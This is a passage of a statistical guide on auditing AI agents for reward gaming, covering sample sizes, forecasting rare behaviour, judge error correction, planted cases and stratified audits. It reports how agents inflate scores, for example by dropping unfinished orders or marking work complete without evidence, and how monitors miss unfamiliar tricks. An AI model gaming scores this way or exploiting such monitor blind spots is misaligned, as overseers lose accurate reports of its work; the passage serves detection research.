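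The 0.23% limit does not hold for new tasks of the same kind, because rollouts of one task tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* defines it as the variance of an estimate under the actual design, divided by the variance that simple random sampling would have given. If each task has m rollouts, and r is the correlation between rollouts of the same task, then

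design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The correlation is 0 if rollouts of the same task are no more alike than rollouts of different tasks, and 1 if all rollouts of a task turn out the same way. Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. When groups are large, even a small correlation can greatly reduce it. In a survey of 30 groups of 30 people, a correlation of 0.034 gives a design effect of 2, so the effective sample size is half the number of people surveyed.

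SWE-Marathon has 65 rollouts per task. If the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 64 × 0.3 = 20.2, and the 1,300 rollouts give as much information as about 64 independent ones. The upper limit rises to about 4.6%. Adding more rollouts of the same tasks would barely lower it, because at this correlation 20 tasks can't give more information than about 67 independent rollouts.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, because the data contain no successful exploits from which to estimate it. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar correlation on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. Across up to 64 runs per question, it found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 in whether the answers were correct. A correlation of 0.77 would raise the SWE-Marathon limit to about 11%. However, correct answers may cluster differently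 from gaming. The paper also calculated each correlation from repeated runs of a single agent, whereas the 65 rollouts of each SWE-Marathon task came from 13 configurations, which probably makes them less alike.

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* also multiplies the required sample size by the design effect when the outcome is a count of events. But the design effect is only a rough guide when the count is zero, because the chance of seeing no events depends on more than the variance. Suppose each task is either safe or exploitable, and the correlation is 0.3. Agents would then game the exploitable tasks about a third of the time, and the upper limit on the average rate would be 4.6%, the same as the design effect gives. If rates instead vary smoothly between tasks, following a beta distribution with the same correlation, more tasks have a low but nonzero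 rate of gaming. The rollouts are then more likely to include some gaming, so the limit falls to 1.8%.

A benchmark designer who wants to estimate what share of similar tasks agents can exploit at all has a sample size of 20, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. That limit assumes that 65 rollouts would reveal any exploitable task. But if agents successfully gamed a task in 1% of rollouts, 65 rollouts would miss it 52% of the time.

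The 20 tasks were also not a random sample. Before releasing the benchmark, its developers had agents attack the tasks and then patched 12 exploits. If 15% of the tasks had remained exploitable, about the share in Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of 20 would have only a 4% chance of containing none. At 10%, the chance would be 12%. The clean record therefore suggests that the patched tasks are harder to exploit than those in a typical benchmark, but 20 tasks are too few to show that exploitable ones are rare.

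Clustering also widens error bars. Desai and colleagues use a standard error that treats every trial as independent, which gives 3.1 percentage points for GPT-5.5's 26.0% bypass rate. With ten rollouts per task and a within-task correlation of 0.3, the standard error for new tasks is about 6.0 points.

### More tasks or more rollouts per task

An auditor with a fixed budget can check many tasks a few times each, or a few tasks many times. Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of an average score into two parts. With n tasks and T rollouts of each,

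variance = (variance between tasks)/n + (variance within tasks)/(n × T)

The budget fixes the total number of rollouts, n × T, so the second part stays the same however the auditor divides them. The first part shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so the best plan is to use as many tasks as possible and repeat them only when there are no more. In their example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, and the budget is 400 rollouts. Using 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than using ten tasks 40 times each.

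The table applies this to the 1,000 audits in the invented case. The limits use the design effect with a correlation of 0.3. In the last column, 1% of tasks are exploitable and the model games 30% of rollouts on those tasks, so the overall gaming rate is 0.3%.

| Tasks | Rollouts audited per task | Approximate upper limit if the audit is clean | Chance of finding gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.30% | 95% |
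| 200 | 5 | 0.66% | 81% |
| 50 | 20 | 2.0% | 39% |
| 10 | 100 | 8.8% | 10% |

Repeated rollouts make sense when the claim is about particular tasks. A company whose agent runs the same 20 jobs every night needs to know how often the agent games those jobs, and testing it on other tasks would not help. Repetition also helps establish whether a suspicious task is exploitable. It may also be all an auditor can afford, because new tasks can be expensive to build. Each SWE-Marathon task, for example, needed a human-written solution and a set of hidden checks.

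New tasks help only if they pose different problems. The Accio Team found that tasks generated from one template can look diverse because their details change, but still pose essentially the same problem. An auditor should count such a group as one task, or at least expect its results to be strongly correlated. The same applies to tasks that share a grader.

### Forecasting the worst query

Risk can also vary between queries of the same kind. Gaming may be very unlikely on most coding requests but likely on one in 100,000. A small evaluation will probably miss such a request, but a deployed model may receive one every day.

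Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast how risky the worst query will be. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in an evaluation set, usually of 100 to 1,000 queries.
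2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the fraction of queries that score higher, and fit a straight line through the points: log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. The forecast score is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability as p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

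Suppose the fitted line puts the elicitation probability at 0.01% or more for one query in 100, and at 0.1% or more for one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log p by 0.75. The worst query's forecast elicitation probability is 0.56% among 10,000 queries, 2.1% among 100,000 and 5.4% among a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluation sets of up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Low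 forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

They also forecast the chance that at least one query in a deployment produces the behaviour, which can be high even if no single query is very risky.

Using the method for reward gaming would take a lot of sampling and checking. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific piece of text, which a model can calculate without generating any outputs. An agent can game a task in many ways, so an auditor would have to sample each query repeatedly and check the results. Even for one query, a very low rate is hard to estimate. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs from each of 10,000 queries. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the experiment needed at least a million outputs. A keyword search could check those automatically,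 whereas 1,000 expert audits would cover only ten queries at 100 outputs per query.

The forecast also assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the highest scores in the evaluation, and that the evaluation includes the kinds of query that will be riskiest in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examine both assumptions in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They tested 11 language models on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models.

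This is much worse than the 34% that Jones and colleagues found, perhaps because they generated all the queries for a given substance with the same instruction, which made their evaluation and deployment sets very similar. Real traffic mixes many kinds of request, and a small sample may miss the riskiest kind. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

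Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so developers should also check it with measurements not used in training.

Angell and colleagues had better results when they used estimates for individual queries to forecast risk on unseen ones. Their data consisted of 309 harmful requests, each paraphrased 25 times. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 queries to the evaluation set and the rest to the deployment set. The forecasts matched the deployment risk well. But if they split the paraphrases individually, nearly every request in the deployment set also had a paraphrase in the evaluation set. The test would then show that the method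 works for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting risk for new kinds of request.

### When a limit applies to new traffic

A limit from test tasks or past traffic applies to new traffic only if the two are alike in the ways that affect gaming. The model and its tools need to be the same, and the new traffic needs to contain similar tasks in similar proportions.

Small changes in a task's environment can greatly change the gaming rate. Thaman found that agents took shortcuts in 6.5% of attempts in the original benchmark, but in only 0.8% after stricter evaluation and limits on file access, while task success stayed at about 83%. A company that audits its agent in the stricter environment and deploys it in the looser one could therefore underestimate the gaming rate by a factor of eight. Longer tasks also led to more shortcuts, which were rare when a task had one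 or two linked steps and rose sharply when it had five.

Past traffic is usually more realistic than test tasks. Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations with a new model to predict whether behaviours would become more or less common. For behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from challenging prompts. The method also gave useful forecasts with public chat datasets, so outside researchers could use it without access to private logs. But they name the realism of simulated tool responses as a central difficulty, which is a serious problem for coding agents because they do most of their work through tools. For severe risks too rare to show up in replayed traffic, OpenAI recommends targeted evaluations.

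New kinds of task can undermine a limit even if the model behaves exactly as before on the old ones. Suppose 1% of next month's requests are of a kind that was absent from the audited pool, and the agent games 10% of them. In the invented case, this would raise the gaming rate from 0.05% to about 0.15%. The auditor cannot know this in advance, and past audits cannot rule out that the agent will game every one of the new requests. If U is the limit from the audit and s is the share of new requests, the only safe limit on the overall rate is

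(1 − s) × U + s

If the upper limit on the gaming rate in old traffic is 0.30% and 1% of requests are new, the upper limit on the overall rate is 1.3%. More audits of the old traffic cannot bring it below 1%, but auditing the new requests separately could.

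## When auditors and automated judges mislabel outputs

The calculations so far assume that every audit is correct. Real auditors miss some gaming and sometimes flag honest work as gaming. When gaming is rare, misses make the upper limit on its rate somewhat too low, but false alarms can make the estimated rate many times too high.

### Missed gaming

An audit with sensitivity s catches a gamed output with probability s, so auditing a random output produces a hit with probability ps instead of p. The chance that all n audits are clean becomes (1 − ps)^n, and the upper limit on p becomes about 3/(ns). After 1,000 clean audits, the limit is 0.30% with perfect sensitivity, 0.37% with 80% sensitivity and 0.60% with 50% sensitivity.

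Missing some gamed outputs also lowers the power. In the invented pool, a drop to 80% sensitivity reduces the chance of at least one hit in 1,000 random audits from 39% to 33%, and raises the number of audits needed for a 95% chance from about 5,990 to 7,490.

Many published zero counts come without an estimate of s. SWE-Marathon, for example, did not measure how many exploits its judge missed, so the 0.23% limit holds only if it missed none. Human experts are also an imperfect standard. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), three software engineers independently judged whether coding transcripts contained gaming. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.776. If about half the transcripts contained gaming, as in the final dataset, two engineers would have agreed on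 roughly 89% of all the transcripts.

### False alarms

Suppose a language-model judge reads all million outputs in the invented case. It has 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, so it wrongly flags a smaller share of clean outputs than the monitor does. It catches 400 of the 500 gamed outputs but also flags 4,998 of the 999,500 clean ones. The apparent gaming rate is 0.54%, about 11 times the true rate, and 93% of the flagged outputs are clean.

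Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of content to estimate how often users see posts that break the rules. If f is the false-alarm rate, the relative error in the measured rate is approximately

f/p − (1 − s + f)

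Misses can at most hide all of the real cases, but for a fixed false-alarm rate f, the number of false alarms per real case is roughly f/p, which grows without limit as the prevalence p shrinks. When 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positives false. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

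### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from the apparent rate to the true one. With specificity c, the apparent rate a is

a = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

The first term counts the gamed outputs that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. In the invented case, subtracting the 0.5% false-alarm rate from the apparent rate of 0.53975% leaves 0.03975%, and dividing by 0.795 gives the true rate of 0.05%.

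This correction works only if the auditor knows the specificity almost exactly. If the auditor believes it is 99.6% instead of 99.5%, the corrected rate is 0.18%, more than three times the true rate. If the auditor believes it is 99.4%, the corrected rate is negative. An error in the sensitivity does much less harm. If the auditor believes it is 60% instead of 80%, the corrected rate is 0.067%.

To measure specificity, the auditor runs the judge on outputs known to be clean. By the rule of three, showing that the false alarm rate is below the 0.05% gaming rate takes about 6,000 clean outputs with no false alarms. The judge in this example would raise about 30. To correct for its false alarms precisely, the auditor would need about 126,000 clean outputs, enough that uncertainty in specificity adds a standard error of no more than half the true gaming rate.

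### Corrected estimates from language-model judges

Several recent papers adapt the correction to language models that judge other models. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set that humans have also labelled. They apply the Rogan-Gladen formula and widen the confidence interval to account for the uncertainty in both estimates. In simulations with 200 calibration labels, 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, their 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it.

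The method was also tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Its intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals of that width may be acceptable for a win rate near 50%, but they are far too wide to estimate a gaming rate of 0.05%.

The method assumes that the judge's errors depend only on the true label, and that they are the same in the calibration set as in the outputs under study. The proportion of gamed outputs can differ between the two sets, which helps when gaming is rare because the auditor can fill the calibration set with known gamed outputs instead of waiting for them to turn up.

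The judge is worth using only if it improves on what the auditor could learn from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compare their judge-assisted estimate with one from a plain random sample that uses the same number of human labels. The judge helps most when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. At a gaming rate of 0.05%, a judge with 80% sensitivity would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.024% to meet their condition for beating human labels alone. The judge in the invented case has a false-alarm rate about 20 times that limit.

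*Prediction-powered inference* takes the share of all outputs that the judge flags and subtracts the judge's average overcount, measured on a random sample that experts have also labelled. It doesn't require estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. A tuned version also adjusts the weight given to the judge, so a poor judge has little influence on the estimate.

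The table applies their formulas to the invented case, with 1,000 random expert audits and a judge that has read the whole pool. It assumes the experts make no mistakes. The formulas are approximate with so few hits, but the differences are large.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expert audits alone | 0.071 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.28 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.23 |
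| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.069 |

The first two ways of using the judge are worse than ignoring it. The tuned version weights the judge's flags at only 0.07 and reduces the standard error by 3%. A million extra labels barely help here because most of the judge's flags are false alarms.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to plausible ranges, which introduces some bias but reduces variance. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% with separate error rates fitted at different levels of the judge's confidence. But the ranges come from the human-labelled sample, and 61% of random samples of 1,000 would contain no gamed outputs. With such a sample, the paper's default range for the judge's sensitivity is 12.5% to 87.5%, which rules out very little.

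### Certifying that a rate is below a threshold

A company may only need to show that its gaming rate is below some threshold. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that uses a small human-labelled set and a large judge-labelled one. It first converts the threshold t into the share of outputs the judge would flag if the true rate were exactly t:

t′ = f + (s − f) × t

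It then lowers this cut-off to allow for sampling error. For a 5% risk of passing a model at the threshold, the cut-off is

t′ − 1.645 × √( t′(1 − t′)/N + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ )

where N is the number of judge-labelled outputs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of gamed and clean outputs in the human-labelled set. The model passes if the judge flags a smaller share than this. Fewer human labels mean a lower cut-off, so uncertainty about the judge makes the test harder to pass.

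Feng and colleagues tried the test on synthetic data with a 25% threshold, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, and on datasets of toxic comments and unsafe answers. The test kept the risk of passing a bad model at about 5%. With an accurate judge, it passed good models more often than a test using the human labels alone, but with a weak judge it could do worse. Prediction-powered methods usually beat the test. An ideal version of the test, given the judge's exact error rates, did better than any practical method.

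The test works poorly when gaming is rare. In the invented case, a 0.1% threshold becomes a flagged share of 0.58%. With 1,000 clean controls, the allowance for sampling error lowers the cut-off to 0.21%, even if the auditor knows the sensitivity exactly. A model that never games would fail, because false alarms alone would put its flagged share at 0.50%. The auditor would need about 22,000 clean controls to give that model an even chance of passing, whereas it would be certain to pass under a plan of 2,995 error-free expert audits.

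The 5% guarantee also weakens when failures are rare. It relies on a normal approximation that becomes more accurate as the human-labelled set gains more failures, but a random set of 1,000 from the invented pool would contain 0.5 failures on average. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that future versions use exact limits such as Clopper-Pearson.

### Judges whose errors vary

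All these corrections become less reliable if the judge's error rates differ across models or tasks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examines the effect of measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them to compare models. On biology questions, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.09 and 0.18 for two judges grading one model's answers, but 0.38 and 0.53 for the same judges grading another's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models ranked the less accurate one first with high confidence.

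Fiedler recommends reporting this sum for each model before trusting a corrected result. The sum is a useful warning when rates are moderate, but it would not help in the invented case, where the judge scores 0.795. That is higher than any judge in Fiedler's mathematics and biology tests, yet the corrected result is still too fragile to use.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies judges whose errors depend on the agent's trajectory, the sequence of actions it took. The paper cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent with longer trajectories would look worse than it is, even if the judge was not told which agent it was grading.

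They derive the bias that results from correcting every agent with the same error rates. If s₀ and c₀ are the sensitivity and specificity in the calibration set, and s* and c* are the values for the agent under study, then

bias = [ p × (s* − s₀) + (1 − p) × (c₀ − c*) ] / (s₀ + c₀ − 1)

When gaming is rare, p is small, so the second term dominates. A judge with 99.5% specificity on the calibration set but 99.4% on this agent's work would add 0.13 percentage points to the estimate, which is two and a half times the true rate in the invented pool.

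Ameur and colleagues tested a single correction for the judge's errors on a partly synthetic benchmark with four agents. The correction produced biases in the success rate of up to 24.5 percentage points and, even with exact average error rates for the calibration set, never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 trials. When they instead corrected the judge using human labels for a random sample of each agent's trajectories, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. This method needs accurate human labels but not a correct model of the judge's errors. The benchmark also measured success rates, which are much easier to estimate than a rate of 0.05%.

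### Confirming every positive

The simplest remedy for false alarms is to check every positive again. Suppose 0.05% of outputs involve reward gaming, and the auditor screens 1,000 random outputs with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. The screen will produce about 5.4 positives on average, of which only 0.4 are real, so a careful second check adds little work. If the second check clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps all the real cases, the apparent rate falls from 0.54% to 0.045%, close to the true rate.

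The second check has to fail for different reasons from the first. Ameur and colleagues point out that a majority vote over repeated calls to one judge can make its errors more frequent. If a judge wrongly flags a certain kind of clean output 70% of the time, the majority of three independent calls will flag it 78% of the time. A reviewer who runs new tests or reads the original request is more likely to notice the mistake than another call to the same judge.

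Extra human reviewers can reduce false alarms. On one set of expert-labelled content, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three trained reviewers had a false-alarm rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's. A single reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the clean items. If 0.05% of outputs involved gaming, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber the real cases. Many false alarms at Pinterest are borderline cases, so an auditor also needs a written rule for what counts as gaming.

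Rechecking flagged outputs doesn't catch missed gaming, because outputs that the first check cleared never get a second one. It can even add misses. If the second check confirms only 90% of real cases, the combined sensitivity drops from 80% to 72%, and the upper limit on the gaming rate after 1,000 clean audits rises from 0.37% to 0.42%. The remaining error is still much smaller than the one caused by false alarms, and an auditor who knows the combined sensitivity can roughly correct for it by dividing the number of confirmed hits by that figure.

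### Telling gaming from honest failure

Honest failures are the clean outputs most likely to cause false alarms. An agent's score can exceed its real progress because it gamed the score or because it made a mistake. Kezendirane (2026) built a task in *Hacking or Just Failing?* to test whether monitors can tell the difference. The agent must match orders with their delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders in its submitted list that it has marked complete. It can game the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without citing their records. An honest agent can get the same inflated score by recording wrong quantities.

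Kezendirane labeled each run by replaying the agent's actions, undoing the suspected manipulation in the final state and recalculating the score. If the score fell, the manipulation had inflated it.

The main comparison used 60 runs by Llama 3.1 8B. They included 14 attempts at gaming and 35 honest failures, of which 29 had inflated scores. Kezendirane used the AUC to measure how well each monitor ranked the gaming attempts above those 29 failures. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen gaming attempt gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

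Llama 3.1 8B, used as the monitor, had an AUC of 0.64. It caught 4 of the 14 attempts and flagged none of the 35 honest failures. With a different prompt, it caught 13 attempts but also flagged 20 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, had an AUC of 0.80. It caught 9 attempts and flagged one honest failure. The 95% interval for its AUC is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93, because there were so few attempts. A simple program that looked for the two known tricks caught all 14 attempts and also flagged one honest failure.

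Because honest failures are far more common than gaming, even one false alarm per 35 honest failures can make most flags wrong. Suppose 200,000 of the million outputs in the invented case were honest failures, and a monitor performed as Gemini did here. It would catch about 320 of the 500 gamed outputs and flag about 5,700 honest failures, so only about one flag in 20 would point to gaming.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted cases

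Ordinary audits rarely find enough gaming to show how much of it reviewers miss. To measure this, the auditor can mix known gamed outputs in with the ordinary ones, without telling reviewers which are planted, and count how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers also should not know how many planted outputs to expect, since people may search harder when they expect to find something.

If reviewers catch all 60 planted outputs, the miss rate could still be as high as 4.9%, by the same calculation as for a clean audit. The planted outputs also use up 60 of the 1,000 audits, leaving 940 for real outputs. If all 940 are clean, the upper limit on the gaming rate is 0.42%. This limit has 95% confidence overall, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error for the gaming rate and another 2.5% for the sensitivity.

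The measured sensitivity applies only to gaming that resembles the planted cases. In Kezendirane's scripted tests, Gemini caught all ten examples of the two known tricks. It caught none of 30 examples of a third trick that no prompt mentioned, in which the agent added orders to its list and completed them to raise its score. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but did not treat it as manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. Llama 3.1 8B, given the full log of actions, flagged all 25 examples in the follow-up test and none of 25 similar honest failures, but every explanation it gave wrongly claimed that the agent had removed orders from the list.

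A clean audit by a monitor like Gemini would therefore provide almost no evidence about the third trick. If half of all gaming used that trick and the monitor caught all the rest, its overall sensitivity would be 50%, and the upper limit after a clean audit would double.

A wider range of planted cases reduces this problem. Deshpande and colleagues built a set of 517 coding transcripts, of which 249 are honest and the rest cover 54 kinds of gaming. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the transcripts, and engineers rejected about a fifth of the candidates they reviewed. GPT-5.2, the best model tested in January 2026, had an F1 score of 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Models did worse on gaming that requires understanding a task's purpose than on gaming visible in the form of the code. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so an auditor cannot use these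 scores as s in the formula 3/(ns).

Artificial examples may also differ from the gaming that a model learns by itself. Kezendirane cites research in which monitors trained on gaming that researchers had prompted often failed to recognise gaming that arose during a model's training. Confirmed cases from earlier audits are more realistic to plant, but they include only gaming that someone has already caught. An auditor can also follow Kezendirane's design and leave at least one kind of planted gaming out of the reviewers' instructions, then report separately how often reviewers catch it.

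## Auditing flagged and unflagged outputs separately

A monitor with too many false alarms to measure the gaming rate can still help the auditor find gaming. In the invented case, the 10,000 flagged outputs make up 1% of the pool but contain 80% of the gaming. A random sample of 1,000 outputs includes only about ten flagged outputs. *Stratified sampling* lets the auditor check many more of them without biasing the result. Before the audit starts, the auditor divides the pool into groups, called *strata*. The auditor then draws a random sample from each stratum and weights its result by the stratum's share of the pool.

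### The stratified estimate

With flagged outputs (F) and unflagged outputs (U) as the two strata, the estimated gaming rate is

p = W_F × (x_F / n_F) + W_U × (x_U / n_U)

Here W is a stratum's share of the pool (0.01 for flagged outputs and 0.99 for unflagged ones), n is the number of audits in that stratum, and x is the number of hits. The estimate is right on average however poor the monitor is, because the audits are sampled at random within each stratum. A poor monitor only makes the estimate less precise.

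The variance of the estimate is

W_F² × S_F² / n_F + W_U² × S_U² / n_U

where S is the standard deviation of a single audit result in the stratum, √(r × (1 − r)) for a stratum with gaming rate r. Flagged outputs have a gaming rate of 4%, so S_F is 0.196. Among unflagged outputs the rate is 0.0101%, so S_U is 0.01005.

In 1934, Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed number of audits among strata to minimize this variance. Under *Neyman allocation*, each stratum gets audits in proportion to W × S, which is 0.00196 for the flagged stratum and 0.00995 for the unflagged one. Flagged outputs therefore get 16.5% of the budget, or 165 audits, and unflagged outputs get the other 835. This split reduces the standard error from 0.071 to 0.038 percentage points. Random auditing would need about 3,500 audits to reach the same precision.

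Most of the gain comes from sampling flagged outputs at a higher rate than unflagged ones. Stratifying in proportion to the pool, with 10 flagged and 990 unflagged audits, reduces the standard error only to 0.070 points.

Audits may also differ in cost, for example because a flagged output might take longer to investigate. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) gives the standard adjustment, which is to divide each stratum's W × S by the square root of the cost of one audit there. If a flagged audit costs four times as much as an unflagged one, the best plan has about one flagged audit for every ten unflagged ones, instead of one for every five.

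The auditor doesn't know S in advance, but a rough guess is usually good enough. When gaming is rare, S is close to the square root of the gaming rate, so an error in the guessed rate causes a proportionally smaller error in S. An auditor who expects 1% of flagged outputs to be gamed, when the true rate is 4%, will audit 91 of them instead of 165, but the standard error rises only to 0.039 points. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) replaces the guess with a measurement from a much smaller model. It runs that model ten times on every input, then uses the model's uncertainty to form the strata and divide the labelling budget.

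If a small pilot audit finds no gaming among unflagged outputs, the auditor might guess that S_U is zero. This is dangerous because the formula would then assign every remaining audit to the flagged stratum. *TS-Neyman* (2026) avoids this by drawing plausible values of S at random, so a stratum whose variance is still uncertain keeps getting audits.

With the best split, the auditor will find about seven hits among the flagged outputs and, 92% of the time, none among the unflagged ones. Seven flagged hits and no unflagged ones give an estimate of 0.042%, so the estimate is usually a little low. But a single unflagged hit adds 0.119 percentage points, which raises it to more than three times the true rate.

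### Cheap to find, expensive to rule out

Stratification helps most when the auditor only wants to find an instance of gaming. Because 4% of flagged outputs are gamed, auditing 74 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one gamed output, compared with 5,990 audits under random sampling. This saving depends on the monitor's *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are gamed, and not on how many gamed outputs the monitor misses. If the monitor flagged only 1,000 outputs, 40 of them gamed, the auditor would still need only about 74 audits, even though the monitor missed 460 gamed outputs.

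An upper limit on the gaming rate has to cover the missed outputs too. Suppose the auditor makes 165 flagged and 835 unflagged audits and finds seven flagged hits and no unflagged ones. The simplest way to get a limit is to calculate one for each stratum and add them. Both limits have to hold at once for the sum to be valid, so the auditor allows a 2.5% chance of error in each:

- Seven hits in 165 audits give a limit of 8.5% for flagged outputs, or 0.085% of the pool.
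- No hits in 835 audits give a limit of 0.44% for unflagged outputs, which is also 0.44% of the pool after rounding.

The total is 0.52%. A clean random audit of the same size would have given 0.30%.

The unflagged stratum contributes over four fifths of that total, although it produced no hits. Learning more about flagged outputs would hardly help. Even if the auditor knew that exactly 400 of them were gamed and could use the whole 5% error allowance on the unflagged stratum, the limit would still be 0.39%.

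This happens because the limit has to allow for gaming wherever the audit was most likely to miss it. The auditor checked one in 61 flagged outputs but only one in 1,186 unflagged ones, so the audit was about 20 times as likely to include a gamed output if the monitor had flagged it. When no audit in any stratum finds gaming, the limit is approximately

3 × the largest value of W / n in any stratum

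In a proportional sample, W / n is the same in every stratum and the limit is 3/n, as in a simple random audit. Any other division of the budget takes audits from at least one stratum, which raises W / n there, so it can't give a lower limit after a clean audit.

The table compares several ways to allocate 1,000 audits across the invented pool. The last column gives each plan's limit in the best case, where the audit finds no gaming.

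| Flagged audits | Unflagged audits | Standard error, in percentage points | Chance of at least one hit | Upper limit if all audits are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 0.070 | 40% | 0.30% |
| 165 | 835 | 0.038 | 99.9% | 0.35% |
| 500 | 500 | 0.045 | over 99.9% | 0.59% |
| 1,000 | 0 | no estimate for the pool | over 99.9% | 99% |

### Sharper ways to combine the strata

Adding separate limits makes the overall limit looser than necessary, because it guards against both strata being at their worst at the same time. Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024) point out in *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* that the auditor needs a limit only on the weighted total. The excess becomes very large with many strata. If an auditor divides the pool into ten equal strata and makes 100 clean audits in each, adding separate limits gives a limit of 5.2% for the pool, while treating the same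 1,000 audits as one sample gives 0.30%.

Hait compares the two approaches for estimates whose error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With J equal strata, adding separate intervals gives a combined interval at least √J times as wide as the one from pooling the data. Separate intervals are still useful if the auditor must report a rate for each stratum, or expects the mix of outputs to change and wants to reweight the results later.

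The auditor can lower the limit by dividing the allowance for error unevenly between the strata. In the example, deciding in advance to allow a 4.5% chance of error for the unflagged stratum and 0.5% for the flagged one lowers the limit from 0.52% to 0.47%.

A method by Wendell and Schmee, published in 1996, does better. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, a chapter of statistics notes with working code, explains how it works:

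1. Choose a possible gaming rate for the whole pool.
2. For every way of dividing that gaming between the strata, calculate the chance of getting an estimate as low as the one observed.
3. Keep the largest of these chances, which belongs to the division most favourable to that rate.
4. Raise the rate until the largest chance falls to 5%. That rate is the upper limit.

In the example, the observed estimate is 0.042%. Any unflagged hit would have raised it above 0.11%, so an estimate this low requires no unflagged hits and at most seven flagged ones. This result is most likely when nearly all the gaming is among unflagged outputs, and under that division the limit is 0.37%.

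*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) proves that, once the auditor has fixed how to rank the possible results, no other valid limit that follows the ranking is tighter than a limit of this kind. Li's example is a machine that works only if both its parts work, where one part has passed all six of its tests and the other all eight. At 90% confidence, combining separate limits for the two parts gives a lower limit of 41.7% on the machine's reliability, while the sharper method gives 68.1%. The six tests alone would give the same 68.1% for a single part, so the two extra tests of the other part add nothing, just as extra flagged audits do little for the limit on the pool.

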